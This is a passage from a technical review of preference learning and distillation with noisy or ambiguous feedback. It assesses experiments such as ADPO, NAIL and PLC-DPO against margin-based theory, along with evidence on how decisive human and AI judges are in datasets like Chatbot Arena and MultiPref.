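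These runs show that selective querying can work with a neural network, in this case one with four hidden units. They don't test the dependence on the margin, because only the number of experts changes and the trained policy always stays where some expert has a margin of 1.

The query rule also differs from the one in the theorem. RAVIOLI must find the plausible rule that disagrees most with its current estimate, which is intractable for a neural network. Sekhari and colleagues replaced the strict limit on plausible rules with a penalty of fixed weight and searched by gradient descent. A weight of 1 mostly gave poor results, so they used 50 for up to three experts and 200 for five. The proof that skipping a question adds no regret relies on the strict limit, so it doesn't cover this version.

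ADPO, the practical version of APPO for language models, departs further from APPO's theorem. APPO queries the expert about a pair when it has too little data to estimate the reward gap, whereas ADPO does so when the estimated gap is small, regardless of how much data supports the estimate. ADPO can therefore keep querying pairs whose true reward gap is small, and it never queries a pair when the estimated gap is large but favors the wrong response. When it doesn't query the expert, it trains on its own predicted preference as if it were the expert's.

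The test used a seven-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 stored comparisons, and ADPO received a label only when it queried one. With 32,000 labels, ADPO averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all the labels and 57.3 for the model before preference training. ADPO's whole lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where ADPO scored 45.5 and DPO 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0.

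Another comparison suggests that choosing which questions to ask did little by itself. Without training on its own predictions, ADPO averaged 58.5 with 38,000 labels, while ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels in the usual order. The experiments did not vary or measure the margin of the stored labels. The query threshold differed between runs, but it describes how cautious the learner is and cannot substitute for the theorem's Δ, which describes how decisive the expert is.

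### Adding numbers with a noisy teacher

The distillation experiments by Sriraman and colleagues follow the theory more closely. In the first task, a small language model receives 31 digits between 0 and 6 and adds them modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. It writes the running total after each digit, so an episode has 31 decisions. For the digits 5, 4 and 6, the correct running totals are 5, 2 and 1.

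The clean teacher is a model that gets every sum right. The noisy teacher has a 0.2 probability of replacing each total with a random digit from 0 to 6. Since the random digit is sometimes correct, the noisy teacher writes the right total with probability 0.829 and each wrong one with probability 0.029, a margin of 0.8. After the first mistake, every later total is random, so the margin is 0.

They compared five ways to train a student. Behaviour cloning trains on chains that the teacher wrote. In the other four methods, the student writes the chain and the teacher responds at each step:

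- OPD-F and OPD-R are standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples each total from its own probabilities.
- NAIL-F and NAIL-R follow the new theory, so the student always writes its most probable total.

In the F (forward) versions, the teacher samples a total and the student learns to predict it. In the R (reverse) versions, the student samples a total, and the score is the teacher's log-probability for that total.

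With the clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest and most of the other methods also worked. With the noisy teacher, NAIL-F and NAIL-R reached perfect accuracy on new sums, while the other three methods learned nothing, even after three million chains.

Behaviour cloning fails because the teacher's chains contain little usable data. A chain has no mistakes with probability 0.829^31, or about 0.3 per cent, so three million chains include only about 9,000 correct ones. An average chain has about five correct totals before the first mistake. The clean teacher had needed about 160,000 correct examples to reach perfect accuracy.

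Sampling may explain why standard on-policy distillation fails even though the teacher also responds to the student's own chains there. If a student has learned the noisy teacher's probabilities exactly and samples from them, it makes mistakes as often as the teacher does, so 99.7 per cent of its chains contain a mistake, and the teacher's responses after that point are random. The same student would make no mistakes if it always wrote its most probable total.

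Sriraman and colleagues also sampled from the NAIL students at low temperatures. At temperature t, a model raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales, so a lower temperature favours the most likely option more strongly. For the student in the calculation, 80 per cent of chains would be free of mistakes at temperature 0.5, and more than 99 per cent at 0.3. In the experiment, both NAIL versions could still learn from the noisy teacher at low temperatures, but NAIL-R got worse as the temperature rose towards 0.5.

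These experiments replace NAIL's weights with gradient descent on a single network and omit the noise that the theory adds to the student. The student imitates the noisy teacher, and picking the most probable total then removes the noise. This can work only if the correct total is the teacher's most probable one, so the method depends on a positive margin along the correct path.

### Varying the noise and the length

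Sriraman and colleagues repeated the task with noise levels η from 0 to 0.2 and with 3 to 31 digits. For H digits, a share (1 − 6η/7)^H of the teacher's chains contain no mistakes:

| Noise level η | 3 digits | 9 digits | 15 digits | 31 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 67% | 52% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 18% | 6% | 0.3% |

NAIL was stable at nearly every combination. Behaviour cloning deteriorated where long chains and high noise left few correct demonstrations. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the predicted dependence on noise, and the results go in the predicted direction. But Sriraman and colleagues show learning curves and don't calculate how many chains behaviour cloning needs for a given accuracy, so the exponential growth in that number remains untested.

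In some intermediate cases, behaviour cloning learned faster with a little noise than with none, contrary to the prediction. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that mild noise can make the student more robust by exposing it to situations a perfect teacher never gets into.

The design also exaggerates the harm from mistakes, and the paper describes its noise model as pessimistic. After its first mistake, the teacher responds at random, so the rest of its demonstration is useless. A teacher that kept adding correctly from the wrong total would still demonstrate the rule at every later step. Even the "clean" teacher (η = 0) responds at random once the student makes a mistake, which probably explains why OPD-F stayed near chance with that teacher. Part of NAIL's advantage therefore comes from how the design treats mistakes, and would shrink if the teacher could help a student recover.

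### School mathematics at temperature 4

The second task is GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher is a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student is a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. The teacher solves 59.89 per cent of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. The student solves 9.09 per cent before training. Each method trains the student on the same 400,000 problems from a similar dataset.

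With the teacher at temperature 1, all four on-policy methods did much better than behaviour cloning. OPD-F and NAIL-F reached about 40 per cent, and the reverse versions levelled off slightly lower. With the teacher at temperature 4, behaviour cloning and both OPD versions scored zero, while NAIL-R improved on the untrained student. According to the paper's main text, only NAIL-R remained effective, but according to the appendix, both NAIL versions kept improving and passed 9.09 per cent. The appendix is probably right, because in a separate experiment every blend of the two losses improved gradually, including pure NAIL-F.

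A student can learn from a teacher that never gets an answer right, because raising the temperature changes how often the teacher picks its most likely word but not which word that is. Suppose one word has probability 0.999 at temperature 1, and 100,000 other words share the rest equally, with 10^(−8) each. At temperature 4, the top word's probability drops to about 0.001, so the teacher writes gibberish. But each other word has a probability of only about 0.00001, so the top word is still about 100 times as likely as any of them. The margin is tiny but positive, as in the theory of noise that spreads over many actions.

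NAIL-R's success is weaker evidence about learning from noisy answers than it seems, because the reverse versions receive the teacher's exact log-probability for the student's word instead of a random draw from the teacher. At temperature 4, the difference between two words' log-probabilities is exactly a quarter of the difference at temperature 1, so these scores preserve the teacher's ranking without sampling error. NAIL-F learns from single draws, as in the theorems, so its results are more relevant. OPD-R receives the same kind of score as NAIL-R and still fails, which suggests that how the student generates its text also matters.

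The experiment uses only two temperatures, so it can compare methods but can't show how performance depends on the margin. The student is also smaller than the teacher and probably can't reproduce its policy, whereas the theorems assume it can.

### Reward models and unclear comparisons

Luo and colleagues varied the clarity of comparisons directly. Each of their simulated prompts is a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses, whose rewards differ by at most 4 in the main experiment. They replaced the preference probability for 10 to 80 per cent of the 16,384 training comparisons with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a network with four layers of 64 units to learn the rewards and measured its regret on clean test prompts. Regret rose and became more variable as the share of unclear comparisons grew, with both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone links and with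 three kinds of reward function.

The experiment confirms that unclear answers increase regret, but it doesn't test the exponent in their theorem, because the exponent never changes. The new probabilities average one half and have nothing to do with the prompt. If they replace a share s of the comparisons at random, the chance that the expert favours a given response falls from p to

(1 − s)·p + s/2.

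Random flips at a rate of s/2 would have the same effect, which is to multiply every margin by 1 − s. The reward gap passes smoothly through zero, so the margins satisfy the soft condition with ρ = 1 both before and after the corruption.

At s = 0.8 the margins are a fifth of their original size. The number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of this factor, so the 16,384 comparisons are about as informative as 650 clean ones. Higher regret is therefore expected, as it would be with a smaller dataset.

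None of the experiments here tests the exponent, which would require experts with different values of ρ. Researchers could draw the margins so that P(m ≤ t) = t^ρ and plot regret against the number of rounds T on logarithmic scales. For SAGE, the theory then bounds the growth of total regret by T^(1/3) at ρ = 1 and T^(1/5) at ρ = 3, up to logarithmic factors.

### Flipped labels and ties

Experiments on stored comparisons usually simulate noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses at random. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that their corrected DPO loss was more robust to these swaps than ordinary DPO in tests on film reviews and dialogues. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) propose a method that also allows for ties, where neither response is clearly better.

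PLC-DPO compares the reward gap that the model currently assigns to a pair with the recent average. The method trains mostly on the recorded label if the gap strongly agrees with it, and mostly on the reversed label if the gap strongly disagrees. If the evidence is weak, it gives more weight to a loss that pushes the gap towards zero. The method starts as ordinary DPO and introduces these corrections gradually, because the early gaps are unreliable.

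Cho and colleagues flipped 5 to 30 per cent of the labels and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model then compared the trained model's answers to a small set of questions with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows four of the methods they compared. ROPO filters out suspicious pairs, and RE-PO splits each pair's weight between its recorded and reversed order.

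| Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO has the highest win rate in every column, including the one without flips, so much of its lead doesn't come from correcting the injected noise. The set has about 80 questions, so the standard error is roughly 5 points. That may be why PLC-DPO and ROPO appear to improve when the flip rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. According to the theory, a flip rate of 30 per cent multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 6, but win rates on one fixed dataset can't confirm that factor.

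The poor results for rDPO may not count against Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used that name for their method, but Cho and colleagues cite a different paper, by Park and colleagues, for the method they call rDPO.

In a seven-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO's average weight on reversing the label rose from 0.27 to 0.47 as the flip rate went from 5 to 30 per cent. These weights are far higher than the flip rates, and Cho and colleagues warn against using them to judge whether labels are correct. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time.

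Cho and colleagues simulated ties separately by replacing up to 30 per cent of the pairs with pairs of equally scored responses. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. At 30 per cent ties, PLC-DPO's win rate was 68.5, against 51.6 for RE-PO, which does not treat ties separately.

These two kinds of corruption affect margin conditions differently. Flips leave ρ unchanged, but exact ties put 30 per cent of the pairs at a margin of zero, so P(m ≤ t) is at least 0.3 however small t is, and the soft condition fails for every positive ρ. Audibert and Tsybakov's version exempts exact ties, but a learner that trains on those pairs can still do worse because it fits their arbitrary labels. The experiment is consistent with this, but it compares methods and doesn't measure how regret varies with the distribution of margins.

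### What simulated noise leaves out

Researchers usually make simulated errors independent of the question's content. Suppose an otherwise noiseless judge gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are random, the judge is still more likely to choose the better response in every pair, with a margin of 0.6, and enough data will reveal which response is better. If the judge instead always prefers the longer response, and the longer one is worse in a fifth of the pairs, the overall error rate is the same and the margin is 1 everywhere, but no amount of data from this judge will correct those pairs. PLC-DPO does not protect against this, because the preferences of a model that has learned to favour length will match the wrong labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness when the model and its starting version share systematic errors.

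Simulated experts also tend to be equally noisy on easy and hard questions. The teacher in modular addition is as likely to make a mistake on 1 + 1 as on 6 + 5, and random flips affect obvious choices as often as subtle ones. A person is more likely to be inconsistent when the options are close, as the soft condition describes. Luo and colleagues' expert does this too before they corrupt the data, because its answers follow the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone curve. However, the chosen reward formula determines how often its options are close.

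## Whether human judgments have the assumed margins

The designer of a simulated expert chooses its margins, so only data from people can show how common close calls are in human judgments. The ideal dataset would contain many votes on each of many pairs of responses. Such datasets are scarce because a developer with a fixed budget usually spends it on new pairs rather than on more votes for old ones. Most available figures therefore measure something slightly different from the margins in the theorems.

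### Margins between models

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimated margins from public votes on AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type any prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of questions. Lee measures |p − 1/2|, which is m/2. The table gives m and, in brackets, the number of votes needed to detect a margin of that size.

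| Dataset | Pairs of models | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 0.16 (395) | 0.38 (73) | 0.64 (26) |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 0.09 (1,175) | 0.37 (75) | 0.57 (32) |

"Detect" here means finding a difference at the 5 per cent significance level nine times out of ten. For a margin m, that takes about 10.5/m² votes, or about 260 for a margin of 0.2 and 4,200 for a margin of 0.05. Six of the 34 Arena pairs and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs have a margin of 0.2 or less. On BigCodeArena, voters can run the code that the models write, but 27 of the 66 pairs still have margins that small, so being able to check whether a program works evidently doesn't settle which program people prefer.

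The Arena figures give a rough estimate of ρ. Ten per cent of pairs have margins of at most 0.16 and 25 per cent have margins of at most 0.38, so ρ ≈ ln(2.5)/ln(0.38/0.16), or about 1.1. The same calculation for MT-Bench gives about 0.7. Neither estimate is very reliable. With only 34 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for Arena's 10th percentile runs from 0.11 to 0.37. These are also the pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, a selection that Lee thinks favours clear contests.

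Lee also argues that curated prompts produce larger margins, although MT-Bench's margins are smaller than Arena's at all three percentiles in the table. Lee's explanation is that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate is 0 or 1, and the calculation counts chance in the votes as variation between prompts.

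### What an average over prompts hides

These margins are between models and averaged over prompts, whereas the theorems concern the margin on a single pair of responses. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half ask for a poem, and one model always writes the better code while the other always writes the better poem. The margin between the models is then 0, although the margin on every pair of responses is 1.

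Averaging can only shrink margins, because preferences in opposite directions cancel. If the margin between two models is M, the average margin on single pairs is at least M. This also limits how many pairs can be close calls. If a share s of them have a margin of at most t, the average is at most t·s + (1 − s), so

s ≤ (1 − M)/(1 − t).

For the median Arena pair, M = 0.64, so the share of prompts with a margin of 0.1 or less could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. For two evenly matched models, the inequality doesn't limit this share. A list of margins between models therefore can't establish or rule out a hard margin or a value of ρ for responses.

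Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of margin are largely unrelated. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. The majority labels of the experts and the crowdworkers differed on 48 per cent of pairs from closely matched models and on 51 per cent of pairs from widely separated ones. If evenly matched models mostly produced evenly matched responses, the two groups should have disagreed more often on pairs from closely matched models.

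One of Lee's datasets, Pick-a-Pic, allows margins to be estimated for single prompts. It contains votes on images that different models generated from the same prompt, and 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14 per cent) have an estimated margin of 0.2 or less. These estimates can be noisy, because a comparison may have as few as ten votes. With exactly ten votes, a comparison with a true margin of zero will have an estimated margin above 0.2 about a third of the time, and one with a true margin of 0.6 will have an estimated margin of 0.2 or less 12 per cent of the time.

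### Ties

Lee's main analysis leaves out tie votes. The median tie rate among well-sampled Arena pairs is 11.4 per cent, and it rises to 21.1 per cent among pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less. Across all the well-sampled pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin is −0.575. People seem to declare ties more often when the decisive votes are closely split, as we would expect if both are signs of a close call.

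Other collections have more ties. They make up 31 per cent of the 57,477 Arena votes in a study by Wenqian Xing, discussed below, and 26 per cent of the individual judgments in MultiPref, according to *ResponseRank*.

Leaving ties out makes people look more decisive. If each tie counts as half a vote for either side, the margin shrinks by exactly the tie rate. Lee finds that this lowers the 10th percentile on Arena from 0.27 to 0.21. (The starting figure comes from an appendix and doesn't match the 0.16 in the main results.)

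### How often people agree

If two people answer a question independently, and each names the favoured option with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²)/2.

If the agreement rate averaged over many pairs is a, the average of m² is therefore 2a − 1. Complete agreement means the margin is 1 on every pair, and 50 per cent agreement means every judgment is a coin flip.

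*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few tests in which the same people answered twice. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They made the same choice 68 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) margin of 0.6. The standard error of that percentage is about 5 percentage points, so the margin could be from 0.4 to 0.75.

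Agreement between different people is at a similar level. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs, whereas 60 to 75 per cent is more usual. These rates correspond to margins of 0.77 and 0.45 to 0.71. All of these conversions are rough because participants in both studies could also choose a tie.

The noise in human judgments seems to depend on how close the options are. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares AI systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge matched people's decisive preferences 72 per cent of the time, more often than two people matched each other. The judge and people agreed more often when the judge's scores were further apart. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this increase, and the increase is evidence against the constant flip rate that many simulations assume.

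Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, directly counted the pairs on which annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These diverging pairs make up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response. None of this suggests a hard margin near 1, but we can't tell from an average of m² how many margins lie close to zero.

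### Estimating the exponent from several votes

One vote per pair is not enough to estimate ρ. Suppose a website shows the two responses in random order. Someone who votes by flipping a coin will choose the left response half the time, and so will a noiseless expert, because the better response is on the left half the time. Their votes look the same, even though the coin-flipper has a margin of 0 on every pair and the expert has a margin of 1. A researcher could pool votes on similar pairs, but the estimate would then depend on the researcher's assumptions about similarity.

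A second vote changes this. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) give the example of many coins, each tossed twice, in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up for a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be fair, since biased coins would produce more matching pairs. More generally, they show that if p is a coin's probability of heads, t tosses per coin reveal the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^t, and nothing else about how p is distributed.

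For comparisons in random order, two votes reveal the average of m². A third vote makes that average more precise but adds nothing new, and a fourth reveals the average of m⁴. Four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, are still too few. Consider three populations of pairs:

| Margins | Share with a margin of 0.1 or less | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% | Soft, ρ = 1 |
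| 0.19 on half the pairs, 0.79 on the rest | 0% | Hard, m₀ = 0.19 |
| 0 on 44% of pairs, 0.77 on the rest | 44% | None with ρ > 0 |

In all three cases, the average of m² is 1/3 and the average of m⁴ is 1/5, up to rounding. Four votes split 4–0 on 40 per cent of pairs, 3–1 on another 40 per cent and 2–2 on the remaining 20 per cent in each, so even a million pairs with four votes each could not distinguish them.

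With more votes per pair, one could estimate ρ as follows:

1. Draw pairs at random from those the learner will face, and collect k votes on each.
2. Estimate the distribution of p across pairs. Tian and colleagues look for a distribution whose averages match those in the data, while *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) uses the distribution that makes the recorded vote counts most probable.
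3. Convert p to m and plot the share of pairs with a margin of at most t against t, on logarithmic scales. The slope at small t is ρ.

The second step is needed because k votes on a perfect tie typically show a margin of about 1/√k, or 0.2 for 25 votes. Tian and colleagues prove that the error from using the observed vote shares directly shrinks as 1/√k, while the error of their method shrinks as 1/k given enough pairs, which is the best possible order. Fitting a standard curve is also risky. For example, a symmetric beta distribution always has a positive density at p = ½, so it gives ρ = 1 whatever the votes are.

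Two recent papers collected data suitable for testing margin assumptions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs, and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators each judge the same 400 pairs. With c = 1, about 80 of 400 pairs should have a margin of 0.2 or less if ρ = 1, but only 16 if ρ = 2, so a hundred votes per pair should be enough to distinguish the two values of ρ. However, the result would describe only the chosen pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* used open-ended prompts with many good answers and found that people often disagreed, while *Too Good to Be Real?* compared AI answers with answers by real users of a platform.

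In classification, *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) reported that no earlier check of the soft condition on real data was known. In its own experiments, the condition held with moderate constants.

### Differences that are hard to notice

Even if ρ were known, the theorems would still assume that a small margin means a small difference in value, which can be false. Readers may split 50–50 between two medical answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a dangerous error that few readers notice.

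Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of a choice become

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β measures how much of it gets through, and η is a default such as a liking for longer answers. With η = 0, a gap of 0.1 at β = 1 and a gap of 10 at β = 0.01 both give a margin of 0.05. More votes will pin down the margin, but they can't separate β from Δ. Xing shows that any set of rewards at all can fit the votes if the defaults are free to vary from pair to pair.

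This undermines the argument that a learner's most likely mistakes also add the least regret. If regret is measured by the reward a person would recognize after careful thought, a wrong choice in the second case adds 10 to regret, a hundred times as much as in the first.

Uneven attention can also mislead a learner when every majority is right. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, by equal amounts. People notice the difference between B and C easily, so the log-odds of preferring B to C are 0.5, while those of preferring A to B and A to C are only 0.1. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. All the margins are positive, but no set of rewards reproduces these log-odds, and the maximum-likelihood fit ranks B above A because of B's large margin over C.

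Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Like the triangle-curl, the test measures how far the votes are from fitting any reward, but it covers cycles of any length. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where a reward did fit (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts, which arguably take the most effort to judge.

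The effect is real but small. After allowing for chance, a reward model loses about 0.001 bits per comparison to it. Xing points out that pooling votes over different prompts and people can create cycles by itself, so the result doesn't establish that limited attention is the cause.

### Groups with firm, opposed preferences

Annotators' pooled votes can split evenly even when each annotator has a clear preference. Suppose half the annotators prefer the shorter of two answers with probability 0.95 and the other half prefer the longer one with the same probability. Each person has a margin of 0.9, but the pooled margin is 0. Asking the same people twice would distinguish this case from one in which everyone chooses at random. They would agree with themselves about 90 per cent of the time and with a random colleague 50 per cent of the time, whereas both rates would be 50 per cent if everyone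 chose at random.

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and found that taste explained more of them than carelessness did. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses contributed in 14 and 24 per cent. A pair can have several causes. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

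*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups of Arena voters, some of which prefer opposite models.

Jha's evidence is harder to interpret. On 2,885 MultiPref pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, yet on 9.2 per cent of these pairs the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. This looks like a conflict between two groups with firm views. But four people drawn from one population would sometimes split this way by luck. Ignoring ties, if everyone had the same margin m on every pair, the expected rate would be

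(1 − m²)²/(2·(1 + m²)²),

which equals 9.2 per cent at m = 0.63. With margins spread evenly from 0 to 1 it would be 14 per cent. To show that the groups differ, one would have to compare disagreement between them with disagreement inside each group.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators diverged as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's. A language model trained on such rewards will learn one group's preferences as if everyone shared them.

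### Experts who are consistently wrong

High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the rate for people, but this larger margin doesn't prove that their judgment was better. Jha reports that three AI judges reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Always presenting the responses in the same order would hide these reversals.

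Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse how such errors affect regret. In each of K episodes, M sources each cast one vote between the learner's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's episode with probability p*, and source i prefers it with probability p_i. For each source, the differences |p_i − p*| may sum to at most ω over the K episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner.

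If the learner knows how its environment works, its regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can improve on the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. If every source is off by 0.01 in every episode, the second is 100. Using 100 sources instead of four reduces the first term to 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

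The proof that ω is unavoidable needs only two actions. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, while every source prefers each action to the reference with probability ½. The sources' differences from the ideal judge add up to at most ω, and their votes carry no information about which action is better, so the learner can only guess. It picks the worse action half the time and loses about ω/2.

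A habit such as favouring longer answers doesn't fade with time, so ω grows in proportion to K, and then no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per episode will shrink. Treating the votes as unbiased can increase regret further. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard learner that does this has regret of order ω·√K, which is 1,000 instead of about 60 when K = 10,000 and ω = 10. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes about which it is very uncertain, but it must be given an upper limit on ω, and votes from the same sources can't provide one.

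### What the remedies lose

Letting people answer "tie" spares them from guessing and helps to separate two of the cases above. An even split with few ties suggests opposed preferences, while many ties suggest either indifference or a difference that people missed. But a tie doesn't show the learner which response is better. If 30 of 100 people prefer the first response, 10 prefer the second and 60 call it a tie, the margin is 0.5 without the ties and 0.2 if each tie counts as half a vote for each response. The theorems don't specify which margin to use. Methods such as PLC-DPO treat ties as a separate case, but they still have to infer which pairs are ties when the data record only a winner.

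Collecting several votes per pair shows which pairs are close calls, but it means that the same number of votes covers fewer pairs. The 12,500 votes in *Artificial Hivemind* cover 500 pairs and could have covered 12,500 with one vote each. Taking the majority discards much of what the extra votes revealed, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the proportion of votes for each response instead. Neither approach corrects an error that all the annotators share.

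*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This makes sense if annotators disagree because some are careless, but if they disagree because their tastes differ, a person with firm minority views is likely to look unreliable.

The simplest remedy is to drop the close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs in which people called one response "much better", because their "slightly better" answers were less consistent when the question was repeated. The public version of HelpSteer2 likewise omits pairs with high disagreement, so an estimate of ρ from it would partly reflect that filtering.

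Filtering by votes also has a limited effect on the margins, because it lowers the constant c but doesn't change the exponent ρ. Suppose the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a developer keeps only the pairs on which four annotators agree. The share with a margin of 0.1 or less falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. But a pair with a margin of zero still passes the filter one time in eight, so the density of the remaining margins is positive at zero and ρ is still 1. More votes per pair would lower c further, but ρ would stay the same.

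The learner will also see close pairs after training, whether or not it trained on them. *Artificial Hivemind* found that the scores of reward models and AI judges tracked human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. The paper suggests this is because these models train mostly on pairs with a clear winner.
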